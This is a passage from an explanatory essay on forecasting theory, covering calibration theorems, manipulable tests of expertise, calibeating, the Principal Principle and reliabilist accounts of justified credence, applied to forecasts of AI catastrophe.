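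*The calibration question* (1984) rejects calibration as a standard, arguing that long-run frequencies have no bearing on whether someone's probability for a particular event is a good one. This objection matters for AI catastrophe because a listener wants the probability of a single event.

Dawid's theorem also depends on the forecaster seeing each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, studied what happens without this feedback. If the forecaster regards a set of events as interchangeable, she should expect to be calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent. Long-range forecasts about AI rarely meet this condition. Someone who answers fifty questions about 2035 in one sitting may base all of them on a single guess about the speed of progress. If that guess is wrong, the answers will be wrong together,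 so even her own beliefs don't justify certainty that she is calibrated.

### How to become calibrated while knowing nothing

Dawid's theorem is about what a forecaster expects, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster with no knowledge can guarantee becoming calibrated on any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent to defeat them. They circulated the paper in 1991 and published it in 1998. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected it on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

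In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra describe forecasting as a game against Nature that a forecaster who never randomises will lose. An opponent who can work out the forecast in advance can always make it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. This strategy fails if the opponent has to fix the weather before the forecaster makes a random draw.

The simplest known procedure comes from Foster and Hart. The forecaster uses only the probabilities 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and does the following each day:

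1. Calculate a *gap* for each of the eleven forecasts: the number of rainy days that followed it, minus the number there should have been. If it rained on 8 of the 20 days with a forecast of 30%, there should have been 6 rainy days, so the gap is +2.
2. If any forecast has a gap of zero, announce that forecast.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has a positive gap and the higher a negative one. Such a pair always exists, because the gap at 0% cannot be negative and the gap at 100% cannot be positive.
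4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities in inverse proportion to the sizes of their gaps.

Suppose the gap is +2 at 30% and −1 at 40%. The forecaster announces 30% with probability one third and 40% with probability two thirds. If it rains, a forecast of 30% widens its gap by 0.7, while a forecast of 40% shrinks its gap by 0.6. If it stays dry, a forecast of 30% shrinks its gap and a forecast of 40% widens its gap.

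Multiplying each old gap by the new error shows whether the gap grows (a positive product) or shrinks (a negative one). With rain, the average product is ⅓ × 2 × 0.7 − ⅔ × 1 × 0.6, or about 0.07. Without rain, it is −⅓ × 2 × 0.3 + ⅔ × 1 × 0.4, also about 0.07, so the expected result is the same whatever the weather. The average is slightly above zero because the two forecasts differ, and a finer scale would reduce it. A slight variant of the procedure limits the average long-run error to half the distance between the two forecasts, which is 5 percentage points here.

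The forecaster has learned nothing from this about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it only improves the calibration of the past record.

Hart's own proof shows why a method that works against every opponent must exist, but not how to construct one. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, he could work out the probability of rain each day and announce it. So for each strategy there is a way of forecasting that is calibrated against it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result about games between two players with finitely many options, then implies that a single randomised way of forecasting does as well against every strategy.

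Hart also calculates how many forecasts this takes. The expected average error is at most 1/N after N³ forecasts, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points takes 1,000 forecasts, and guaranteeing at most 5 takes 8,000. In the XPT, 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. For a record of that length, his formula guarantees only that the expected average error is at most about 33 points.

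### From calibration to almost any test

A stricter test than overall calibration would not necessarily expose a forecaster who lacks knowledge. An examiner could check calibration separately on Mondays, on days after rain, or on any number of other subsets. But *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the list of checks can pass all of them at once, even if the list includes every check a computer could carry out.

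Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003, which *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) summarizes. If a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test, then a completely uninformed one can also choose forecasts that are likely to pass it, whatever happens. In 2008 Eran Shmaya showed that this holds for any *prequential* test, meaning one that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts the expert actually made. Most familiar checks on a track record are prequential.

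The logic resembles Hart's. A fair tester wants true experts to pass, so she designs a test that anyone who announces the real probabilities will probably pass. For every way the world might work, then, some set of forecasts is likely to pass. Reversing the order, as in the minimax theorem, gives a single randomised strategy that is likely to pass however the world works. An impostor can use this strategy, which exists because the test was designed to pass true experts.

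Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A nonmanipulable test* that if an impostor knows the test and prepares for it, the tester can be nearly sure he will pass before she sees any data. A pass therefore doesn't help her judge whether a forecaster is informed.

### Tests that an impostor can fail

The tester can avoid these results if she demands more from the expert, knows more about the events, or can compare the expert with another.

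Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg took the first route in 2006. They proved that there is a test that true experts pass and no randomised strategy can be sure of passing. Their proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that nobody can work out this test's result, even in simple cases.

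Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test without that assumption. The expert must provide a complete theory at the start, giving a probability for the next event after every possible history, including those that never occur. For each theory, the tester specifies in advance a set of sequences that would be practically impossible if the theory were true, and rejects the theory if one of them occurs. The true theory passes with probability 1, and every randomised strategy fails on some sequences. But Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an impostor is *likely* to fail, and they do not recommend the test. It is hard to imagine any forecaster of AI risk writing down such a complete theory.

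A tester who knows something about how the events arise can require less from the forecaster. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* gives a test that needs only the forecasts actually made, provided that the events are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. This assumption is reasonable for repeated tosses of a bent coin, but much less so for the history of a technology, in which later events differ from earlier ones. Olszewski and Sandroni also mention a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that an impostor can pass in principle, but only with a great deal of computation.

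Comparison is the most practical of the three. In *Comparative testing of experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a tester who faces one informed and one uninformed expert can tell which is which. Suppose Ann knows the true probabilities and Bob doesn't. After each event, the tester multiplies the probabilities Ann has given to what happened so far, and does the same for Bob. Comparing the two products is equivalent to comparing their total log scores. The chance that Bob's product ever reaches 20 times Ann's is at most 1 in 20, whatever strategy he uses. To avoid falling far behind, he has to forecast almost as she does, which would make his forecasts useful too.

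This works because Ann is informed. If neither expert knows anything, one may still do better than the other. A draw could mean that both are informed or that neither is. The superforecasters and domain experts in the XPT had roughly equal scores on the questions that resolved, so comparing them does not show whether either group knew much about AI.

### Calibeating

Foster and Hart propose instead to separate calibration from expertise and have someone other than the forecaster do the calibrating. Suppose it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%. The next time she says 70%, the listener reads it as 40%. In general, the listener replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on past occasions when she gave that same forecast.

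Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, the corrected forecasts have a Brier score at least as good as the original score minus the calibration error. They call this "calibeating" because it beats the forecaster by the amount of her calibration error. The guarantee holds for any weather and any forecaster, even if both are chosen to make the correction fail. With eleven possible forecast values, the corrected score may still be up to 0.087 worse than the target after 1,000 forecasts, and up to 0.011 worse after 10,000.

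A listener who has a long enough record of someone's forecasts can correct for bad calibration but not for a lack of resolution. If a forecaster says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one, the listener can learn to read these as 100% and 0%. But a forecast of 50% every day gives the listener no way to tell wet days from dry ones. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) applies the same reasoning to machine-learning models, whose probabilities engineers often adjust afterwards.

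The original proof used the Brier score. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) ask which of these results hold under other proper scoring rules, excluding those with unlimited penalties, such as the log score. If the calibration error is close to zero under the Brier score, it is close to zero under all the others. But calibeating may not carry over from one rule to another. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom calibeats the other under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. Different rules value the same sorting of events differently, which is also why they can rank forecasters differently. To avoid this problem, they group the occasions by both forecasts at once, for instance all the days when the original forecast was 70% and the corrected one 40%. A correction that does well within every such group works for all the rules they consider.

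### Choosing the questions

Human forecasters do not keep a list of gaps and choose randomly between neighbouring probabilities. Foster and Hart say they don't think superforecasters or FiveThirtyEight do this on purpose. They argue that calibration on yes-or-no questions is so easy to achieve that nobody should be surprised to find it. The theorems limit what a good record can prove when a forecaster might be gaming the test, but they are not evidence that any particular person has done so.

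One simpler way to look calibrated is to announce the past frequency every time. Dawid notes that a forecaster who does this will be calibrated as long as the overall frequency approaches a stable value.

Another way is to choose the questions. Dawid's theorem holds even if the forecaster chooses which event to forecast each day, so a calibration check doesn't protect against someone who picks easy ones. The Brier score doesn't either. Imagine a forecaster who only makes predictions about a ten-sided die. Half the time he gives a 10% probability that it will land on 1, and half the time he gives a 90% probability that it won't. In the long run about half of his events happen, he is perfectly calibrated, and his Brier score is 0.09. Murphy's decomposition gives him the same three numbers as the informed forecaster above, although all he knows is how many sides the die has.

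Easy questions can also hide bad answers to hard ones. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.30 on 50 difficult questions, which is worse than saying 50% every time. She then adds 150 questions about events that almost certainly won't happen, such as a small country winning the next football World Cup, and gives each a probability of 1%. If none of them happens, her average falls to 0.075.

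The obvious remedy is to have someone else set the questions and several forecasters answer the same ones. Questions about the die would then give nobody an advantage, because everyone would score 0.09 on them. It also helps to compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as always giving the past frequency. A forecaster who can't beat that rule has shown no knowledge beyond it, however good their calibration is.

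Even when others set the questions, mixing topics can hide a weakness. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on 200 occasions and the event happened on 60 of them, which is perfect calibration. If 100 of those questions were about elections and 10 of the events happened, while the other 100 were about AI and 50 happened, his forecasts were much too high for elections and much too low for AI. The two errors cancel in the combined table. Under Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster should expect to be calibrated on each topic separately, because a question's topic is known before its outcome. Anyone who wants to rely on his AI forecasts should ask for the table for the AI questions alone.

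## Should a forecast guide belief because it tracks objective chance?

A forecaster might be well calibrated because her probabilities match objective chances. Perhaps an election result or a currency crisis has an objective chance, just as the decay of an atom does, and good forecasters can estimate it. One could then argue that because rational credence follows chance, it should also follow good forecasters' estimates.

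If the appeal to objective chance worked, it would complete the argument for trust. It would also explain why listeners should give up their own opinions, because the forecaster would be reporting a fact about the world, like someone reading a thermometer.

### The Principal Principle

The idea that credence should follow chance has a standard formulation, which the philosopher David Lewis published in 1980. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, named it the Principal Principle because it seemed to him to capture all we know about chance. In symbols:

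C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

Here C stands for the credences someone could reasonably have before seeing any evidence, A is the event, and the vertical bar means "given that". E is any other evidence that is *admissible*, meaning that it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. So someone who is certain that an event has a 30% chance, and whose other evidence is all admissible, should have a credence of 30% in it.

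Lewis explains admissibility with a coin toss at noon. Suppose a woman is certain that the chance of heads is 50%. She then learns that the coin's weight is off-centre, that it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. Most people would stop believing that the coin is fair, but if she somehow remains certain of the 50% chance, her credence in heads should stay at 50%. This is because the earlier tosses are admissible evidence, meaning that they are relevant to the noon toss only through its chance. In the afternoon, a reliable witness tells her that the coin landed heads. This evidence is inadmissible because it bears directly on the outcome, and her credence should rise to nearly 100% even though she still thinks the chance just before noon was 50%.

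People are usually unsure what the chance is, so the principle requires them to average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%.

The principle therefore ties a person's credence to what she believes about the chance, not to the true chance, which she may not know. Lewis calls the latter reading absurd, since it would require people to be 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads even if they thought it was biased.

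### Can anyone justify it?

The principle is hard to doubt but also hard to prove. Lewis recognized this difficulty in 1994, when he challenged anyone who calls some feature of reality "chance" to show first that knowledge of it "could constrain rational credence" (quoted in Khawaja 2022, *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*).

In *Objective Probability as a Guide to the World*, Strevens (1999) argued that matching belief to objective chance cannot be justified, whatever chance turns out to be. He criticized an argument by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who treated chance as the frequency an outcome would have in an endless series of trials. Suppose a gambler knows that a coin's frequency of heads is 80%, but his credence in heads is 60%, so he considers bets at 60% odds fair. If he accepts the same bet on every toss, an opponent who backs heads is sure to beat him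 over the endless series.

This argument assumes that the gambler should have the same credence for every toss. According to the encyclopedia entry *Probability and Chance*, Strevens objected that the argument relies on a hidden principle of indifference, a rule for assigning equal credence to cases one has no reason to distinguish. He considered this rule a restricted form of the Principal Principle, which would make the argument circular. Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, thinks that Strevens misread the argument. But he adds that it shows only that ignoring the chances is incoherent, not that doing so will lead to bad results in the real world.

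Strevens proved that someone who bets according to the chances will win over a moderately long run, provided that the frequencies stay close enough to the chances. But they aren't guaranteed to stay close. A coin with an 80% chance of heads can land tails a thousand times in a row. The chance of this is extremely low, but that gives us reason to doubt it will happen only if we should match our credences to the chances, which is what needs justifying.

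Strevens compared the problem of justifying the link between chance and credence to the problem of induction. David Hume pointed out that the sun could fail to rise tomorrow without logical contradiction, and that it is circular to defend inference from past to future on the grounds that it has worked so far. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (Brown and Ben Porath, 2020) quotes Strevens's claim that "mathematics and deductive logic alone" could establish neither this kind of inference nor the link between chance and credence.

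#### The argument from accuracy

Richard Pettigrew has defended the principle with the same mathematics that makes the Brier score proper. If we calculate expected scores using the objective chances, a credence equal to the chance has the best expected score, and any other credence does worse by the square of its difference from the chance.

The argument can work even when nobody knows the chance. Suppose someone has a credence of 90% in heads for the coin whose chance of heads is 35%, 50% or 80%. Moving to 80% would improve her expected score whichever of the three chances is the real one. The gain is 0.01 if the chance is 80%, 0.07 if it is 50% and 0.10 if it is 35%. Pettigrew argues that it is irrational to keep your credences when some other credences have a better expected score on every possible hypothesis about the chances. This reasoning leads to the full principle when it is applied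 to credences about the chances as well as the outcome.

But it isn't clear why she should weight the outcomes by their chances rather than by her own credences. If she uses her credences, her 90% has the best expected score, because the Brier score is proper. Pettigrew starts from a weaker assumption than the Principal Principle, since it rules out only credences that do worse on every hypothesis. But he still assumes that chance should constrain belief, which a sceptic about the principle denies.

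#### The argument from long-run frequency

Another defence of the Principal Principle uses the law of large numbers. In a series of independent trials with the same chance of an outcome, the chance that the outcome's frequency will be close to its chance on each trial approaches 100% as the series grows. If a coin with an 80% chance of heads is tossed a thousand times, the chance that 75% to 85% of the tosses will be heads is more than 99.9%. Khawaja combines this theorem with the premise that people should form beliefs in whatever practicable way has the highest chance of producing mostly true ones. Together, these imply that following the Principal Principle is rational, because in the long run it has a very high chance of leading to true beliefs about frequencies.

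Hoefer calls such reasoning a "glaring circularity". The listener wants to know why a high chance of heads should make her expect heads, and the answer is that expecting heads has a high chance of success. To be persuaded, she would already have to let chances guide her expectations. Khawaja responds that the critics face a similar problem. Even if chances are just patterns in what happens, nobody has seen the whole pattern, so the critics must also settle for a method that is *likely* to find the right chances. This seems correct, but it shows that the difficulty is widespread without removing it.

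Hoefer tries to avoid the circle by defining chance differently. On his view, an event has a chance of x only if events of that kind happen with a frequency close to x, in a stable and random-looking pattern over the whole of history. The frequency will therefore be near x in most moderately long runs of trials, so someone who guesses x will make smaller errors in most runs than someone who keeps guessing a noticeably different number. Because this conclusion is about most runs, Hoefer can state it without the word "probably", which the other arguments rely on. He extends it to single trials by arguing that a series of unreasonable guesses could not add up to a reasonable policy.

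A gambler still has to assume that her own run is typical, which the definition does not guarantee. The derivation is also weaker when there are few trials. Hoefer imagines a roulette wheel with 43 slots, spun only 800 times in all of history. The double zero comes up 32 times, or once in 25 spins. The wheel's symmetry makes its chance 1/43, but neither 1/43 nor 1/25 is sure to be the better guess in most runs of 50 spins. So the best non-circular argument for following chances works well for coins and dice but poorly for rare events.

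#### The argument from meaning

Ned Hall holds that the principle is true by definition, because part of what "chance" means is something that rational credence must follow. This isn't circular, but someone still has to show that the decay rates in a physics textbook are chances in this sense. Hall accepts that nobody can settle by reflection alone whether anything in nature fits the concept. Strevens anticipated this argument and replied that a definition is not enough without a reason to think that something in the world satisfies it. Hoefer objects that Hall asserts his view without arguing for it.

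The lack of a proof of the Principal Principle is no reason to ignore the odds in a casino. People rely on induction without a proof, and if Strevens's comparison is right, the principle is in the same position. The argument can therefore keep the premise that credence should follow chance, as long as nobody claims that logic alone compels it.

### When chances are patterns of events

Reducing chance to patterns makes the principle easier to defend but also creates a conflict with the principle. Lewis also held a theory of this kind. He thought the chances are those given by the best summary of the world's entire history, the one that best combines simplicity, wide coverage and a good fit with what happens. The conflict arises because that history includes the future, so future events help determine what the chances are now.

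Suppose a world's whole history consists of ten coin tosses, and the chance of heads is simply the frequency of heads in all ten. The first six tosses produce three heads. Someone who knows this, and also knows that the chance of heads is 50%, can work out that exactly two of the last four tosses will be heads. Her credence that all four will be heads should therefore be zero, since that would make seven heads in total and the chance would have been 70% all along. But under the Principal Principle her credence should be 1/16, which is the result of multiplying the chances for the four tosses.

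Philosophers call this *undermining*, because the chances leave room for a future that would make them false. In 1994 Hall and Lewis proposed a revised principle to deal with it. Write T for the complete theory of the chances. The revised version is

C(A | T and E) = the chance of A, given T

In the example, the chance of four more heads, given that exactly two of the four tosses land heads, is zero, so the contradiction disappears. The revised principle also sometimes changes ordinary predictions. If four of the first six tosses had been heads, only one of the last four could be, so her credence that the next toss will land heads should be 25%, although the chance is 50%. In effect, the theory of chance contains inadmissible evidence about how the future will turn out.

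This repair has not ended the debate. Ismael (2008), in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug*, found no settled agreement on how to respond. Hoefer advises ignoring the contradiction. He argues that chances are meant for small parts of history and that no prediction anyone would ever make covers enough of it to cause trouble. He seems to be right about forecasting, since the two principles give practically the same answers in a world with a history as long as ours.

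*Unprincipled* (Belot 2024) raises a newer difficulty about learning. If the chances are the best summary of all events, and rational people must follow the chances, then a rational person seems to need to be a universal learner. Such a person, given enough data, would come to believe something close to the laws of chance, whatever those laws are.

No computer program can do this, for the same reason that an opponent who knows a forecast in advance and controls the weather can always make the forecast fail. If a program predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and always output the digit it rated less likely. The resulting sequence follows an exact rule, which would presumably belong in the best summary of the sequence, but the first program never learns that rule.

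Belot works with worlds that consist of endless sequences of this kind. He asks whether any starting credences can satisfy a weak version of Lewis's principle under five simple theories that reduce chance to patterns. Under some of the theories, no starting credences can. Under all five, no starting credences that a computer could calculate can. If human reasoning is no more powerful than a computer's, people cannot follow the principle under any of these theories. Belot finds that more of the theories are compatible with a still weaker principle, and he leaves open whether someone could devise a better theory. His result weakens the hope that a single account could explain both what chances are and why every rational person should follow them, though it doesn't threaten anyone's beliefs about dice.

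### Does a one-off event have a chance?

The tempting argument needs AI catastrophe to have a chance for forecasters to estimate. Whether it does depends on what chances are.

Suppose that a chance is a *propensity*, a physical tendency in a particular situation to produce a particular outcome. A one-off event can then have a chance, just as the decay of a single atom can. The world today might have a tendency of some definite strength towards an AI catastrophe by 2100, and that strength could change. Lewis describes someone who walks through a labyrinth and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at eleven o'clock, fall to 26% after some bad turns and later recover to 78%. In the same way, forecasts of AI catastrophe from 2022 and 2026 could give different probabilities and both have been correct at the time.

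Hoefer objects that nobody could find out how strong such tendencies, or propensities, are. Any frequency is compatible with any propensity strictly between 0 and 1, so inferring propensities from frequencies requires assuming a link between the two. Physicists who accept that assumption can at least count a great many atomic decays, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no such events to count.

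Propensities of intermediate strength also require that the laws of nature leave the outcome open. If the laws are deterministic, the present state of the world already settles whether an AI catastrophe will happen. Lewis concluded that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1. The Principal Principle would then be of no use to a forecaster. Under the principle, her credence in a catastrophe should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. If the only possible chances are 0 and 1, this average is just her credence that the chance is 1, so she would have to decide how likely she thinks the catastrophe is before she could estimate its chance.

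Many philosophers think chances between 0 and 1 can exist in a deterministic world, because some odds on a roulette wheel seem objectively right even though its physics may well be deterministic. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (2011) describes a push by David Albert, Barry Loewer, Elliott Sober and others to recognise objective probabilities in deterministic settings. Albert and Loewer base theirs on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that assigns probabilities to the microscopic states that a large system might be in. In principle, a theory like this could give a probability for almost anything, including an AI catastrophe, but nobody has any prospect of calculating it.

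Hoefer also thinks that chances can exist in a deterministic world, but he ties them to stable patterns. In his example, the 09:37 train has an objective chance of being on time if its arrival times are scattered in a random-looking way and that pattern holds over many months. If the train is nearly always late on Fridays and punctual on Mondays, and the pattern keeps shifting in other ways too, we can still count how often it has been on time, but an objective chance probably doesn't exist.

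On this view, a unique event can still have an objective chance. If the owner of a roulette wheel with 234 slots spun it once and then destroyed it, Hoefer would still say that each slot had a chance of 1/234. The single spin belongs to a broader pattern because the wheel is symmetrical, small differences in how the ball enters lead to widely scattered results, and other wheels with the same features behave predictably in the long run.

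Hoefer does not discuss AI, but an AI catastrophe seems to fail his conditions. There is no record of repeated trials, and no symmetry or well-understood randomising mechanism from which to calculate the odds. One could place it in a broader reference class, such as the arrival of powerful technologies, but would then have to choose the right class. The frequencies in that class would also have to be stable across periods and places, which is hard to believe of technologies as different as printing and nuclear weapons.

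Hoefer considers a similar question about illness. Large groups of women of a given age and background can develop breast cancer at a stable rate, so there may be a chance that a woman of that age and background will develop it within a year. A patient would rather know her own chance. Hoefer doubts that she has one, and says that since nobody could ever know its value, it may as well not exist for science and policy.

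Some forecasts of AI capabilities are better candidates for tracking objective chance. METR can repeat its measurements of task length, so the results could at least form a stable pattern. AI catastrophe may have no objective chance, or one that is already 0 or 1, or one that nobody can measure. In each case, a listener cannot prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3% on the grounds that it is closer to the objective chance.

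### From the expert's number to the chance

Even when an event clearly has an objective chance, the Principal Principle alone doesn't justify adopting an expert's forecast. The principle connects credence with chance, but it doesn't mention experts. A listener who hears an expert say "90%" also needs a reason to think that the chance is likely to be around 90% when this expert says so.

*Probability and Chance* illustrates the gap with a weather report that gives a 90% chance of a hurricane. If the meteorologists are mistaken, the chance may be very low even though they and their audience are confident that a hurricane is coming. Suppose that, after hearing the report, a listener is 70% confident that the meteorologists are right about the chance and 30% confident that they misread their data and the real chance is 20%. By Lewis's averaging rule, her credence in a hurricane should be 0.7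 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, so she can follow the rule without adopting the forecast. Her credence should be 90% only if the chances she considers possible, weighted by her confidence in each, average 90%.

Such a judgement can be wrong even in physics, where the case for objective chances is as strong as anywhere and experts can repeat the trial as often as they like. Brown and Ben Porath describe the history of measuring carbon-14's half-life, the time within which each atom has a 50% chance of decaying. Measurements up to 1961 ranged from 4,700 to 7,200 years. Physicists have since discarded them and settled on about 5,700 years, give or take 30. The two standard methods of measuring neutron decay still disagreed in 2020 by four standard deviations, far more than their stated margins of error could easily explain.

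A calibrated record does not show that a forecast matches the objective chance. Foster and Hart's forecaster, who says 50% every day in a place where it rains every other day, is perfectly calibrated. But if the local climate guarantees this pattern, the chance of rain is 0 on one day and 1 on the next, and her forecast never equals it. A newcomer who doesn't know the pattern may still be sensible to adopt her forecast, but the reason would have nothing to do with the chance of rain on that day.

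The best forecasters also do not always track chances. An official who has secretly seen the election count can predict the announcement with near certainty, and a listener who knows this should believe her. Like the evidence of Lewis's afternoon witness, hers bears directly on the result, so the winner's chance on the morning of the vote no longer matters. A forecaster can therefore be worth listening to without matching the chances. If a forecaster does match them, the listener still needs evidence of this, which the Principal Principle cannot provide.

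### Learning from frequencies without chances

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, thought there were no objective chances. For a subjectivist like him, probabilities are only credences, so disputes about what chances are and which events have them do not arise. But he had to explain why it makes sense to learn from frequencies, such as why eighty heads in a hundred tosses of a bent coin should make anyone expect heads on the next toss if there is no objective chance for the tosses to reveal.

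His answer was *exchangeability*. A person's credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable if she gives the same credence to any two sequences with the same number of heads, regardless of order. She must find heads-tails-heads-tails exactly as likely as heads-heads-tails-tails, but she may find heads-heads-heads-tails more or less likely than either. Here are two sets of exchangeable credences for just two tosses:

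| Result | Open-minded person | Person who never learns |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads, tails | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Tails, heads | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Tails, tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Both people begin with a credence of one half that the first toss will land heads. If it does, the open-minded person's credence in a second head becomes 1/3 divided by 1/2, or two thirds. She has learned from the first toss without any belief about chances. The other person's credence stays at one half, since 1/4 divided by 1/2 is one half, so exchangeability permits learning but does not guarantee it.

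De Finetti proved that anyone whose credences are exchangeable over an endless series has the same credences as someone who believes in chances, spreads her credence over their possible values and updates on the evidence. The open-minded person in the table, for example, matches someone who starts by treating every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The two would make the same bets and respond to the evidence in the same way. They would differ only in that the believer in chances would say she was discovering a physical fact about the coin.

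Critics reply that de Finetti has the explanation backwards. According to *Probability and Chance*, they argue that people treat tosses as exchangeable only because they believe the coin has the same chance of heads each time, and that doing so would be unjustified without this belief. Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold offer a compromise, which Brown and Ben Porath quote. An open-minded person with exchangeable credences expects that, as evidence comes in, other such people will converge on the same betting strategy. In their view, she implicitly believes in chances, or at least in something that plays the same role in her thinking.

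This dispute makes little practical difference to someone who wants to learn from a forecaster's record. Take the weather forecaster who said 20% on 60 days, 12 of which were rainy. A listener who regards those days and tomorrow as exchangeable, and who starts out as open-minded as the person in the table, can use Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of rainy days and two to the total. If the forecaster says 20% again, the listener's credence in rain should be 13/62, or about 21%. She therefore has a reason to roughly adopt the forecast, whether or not rain has an objective chance.

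It does depend on the listener treating tomorrow as one more case of the same kind. She has to assume this exchangeability, because neither the theorem nor the record can establish it. Few people would hesitate to assume it for the weather. But if the forecaster gave a 20% chance to an event unlike anything in her record, the listener would need some further reason to group it with the 60 days of rain forecasts.

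## Relying on a forecaster without appeal to chance

A listener who gives up the appeal to objective chance still needs a reason to treat a forecast of AI catastrophe like the forecaster's earlier forecasts, and the obvious one would be that the forecaster is reliable. Philosophers have long used reliability to explain why some beliefs are justified, and several have extended the idea to credences. Their work bears on when a forecaster is justified in her own forecast, but it doesn't settle whether listeners should adopt it, because they have evidence and opinions of their own.

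### When a credence is justified

Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira is confident because she has noticed that sun followed about nine in ten days like today, while Halim is confident only because he likes the sun. Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, uses this pair to show that two people can hold the same credence with only one of them justified.

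*Reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, explains the difference by how beliefs arise. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, as eyesight does in good light and wishful thinking doesn't. Credences need a different test, because a credence of 60% is neither true nor false.

In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn uses an example about birds to argue that the Brier score is not a suitable test. Whenever a birdwatcher sees a blue patch in a tree, she is 95% confident that it is a blue jay, and 95% of such patches are. When she sees a red patch, she is only 70% confident that it is a cardinal, because berries are red too, and 70% of those patches are cardinals. Both credences seem entirely justified. A timid colleague is only 60% confident about the blue patches, which is clearly too low. Yet the colleague's average Brier score on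 blue patches is 0.17, better than the birdwatcher's 0.21 on red ones. Her score is worse because cardinals are harder to identify, even though she could not have chosen a better credence.

Dunn therefore equates reliability with calibration, which is only one part of the Brier score. On his account, a process is reliable if it is calibrated across both the actual cases and the nearby ones that could easily have happened, so a calibrated track record isn't enough. Suppose a professor lies to every other student who asks him a question, starting with the first of the day. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so everything he has told her is true. Believing him is still an unreliable way to learn, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier. To find the nearby cases, Dunn keeps lasting patterns fixed, such as the laws of nature and the professor's habit, and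 varies accidents, such as the time of Jane's visit. He admits that the distinction between patterns and accidents is vague.

A flawless record of forecasting catastrophes may not show that a forecaster is calibrated across nearby cases. Someone who has always given tiny probabilities to global technological disasters has such a record so far, whether the world was never close to one or escaped nuclear war partly by luck. If the world was never close, he is probably also calibrated across the nearby cases. But if it was lucky, some of those cases contain a nuclear war, and his probabilities may have been too low all along.

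On Tang's account in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, a credence is justified if it matches the objective probability of the event given the evidence the credence actually rests on (its *ground*), and the forecaster has no further evidence that would change this probability. Tang imagines a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days in a city and says 20% every day without looking at the weather data. She is calibrated, but if there are strong signs of rain on Wednesday and she ignores them, her 20% for that day is not justified. Similarly, someone who settled on a probability of AI catastrophe in 2022 and has ignored all the evidence since would not be justified in repeating it now.

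Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a hypothetical frequency, or how often events of this kind would happen across many real and imagined cases in which someone had this kind of evidence. He uses this instead of chance so that his account doesn't depend on whether a deterministic world has chances between 0 and 1. If the world contained a single coin and someone tossed it only once, a credence of 50% in heads could still be justified, because a symmetrical coin would land heads about half the time over many imagined tosses.

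This avoids the dispute about chance but relies on frequencies again. People know enough about coins to say what the imagined tosses would show, but nobody knows how often AI would cause a catastrophe across imagined worlds in which a forecaster had today's evidence. Anyone who did know would not need the forecaster.

Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, though different in approach, count the same credences as justified. A very narrow process, such as forming a 3% credence in a particular event on the basis of particular evidence, produces only one number, so it is calibrated if the event happens in 3% of the nearby cases in which the forecaster has that evidence. That frequency is roughly what Tang means by the objective probability given the ground.

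Pettigrew also distinguishes between a credence that fits the evidence it is based on and one that fits all the evidence a person has. Suppose an urn holds 100 numbered balls, half of them white. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but bases her credence only on the number and remains 50% confident that ball 73 is white. Her credence meets the first standard but not the second. Listeners should want forecasts that fit all the forecaster's evidence, since she may reason well but use only part of what she knows.

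### Why calibration should matter

Even if Dunn and Tang have picked out the right credences, Pettigrew thinks they haven't explained why anyone should want them. A credence could match many quantities, including the proportion of people with the same evidence who have any opinion on the question, so they would need to explain why it is better to match a frequency.

Calibration can't be valuable in itself, because it is too easy to get. Someone can be perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to every statement and its negation. But someone whose only credences are 99% in a single truth and 1% in its negation is not perfectly calibrated, although she is almost exactly right.

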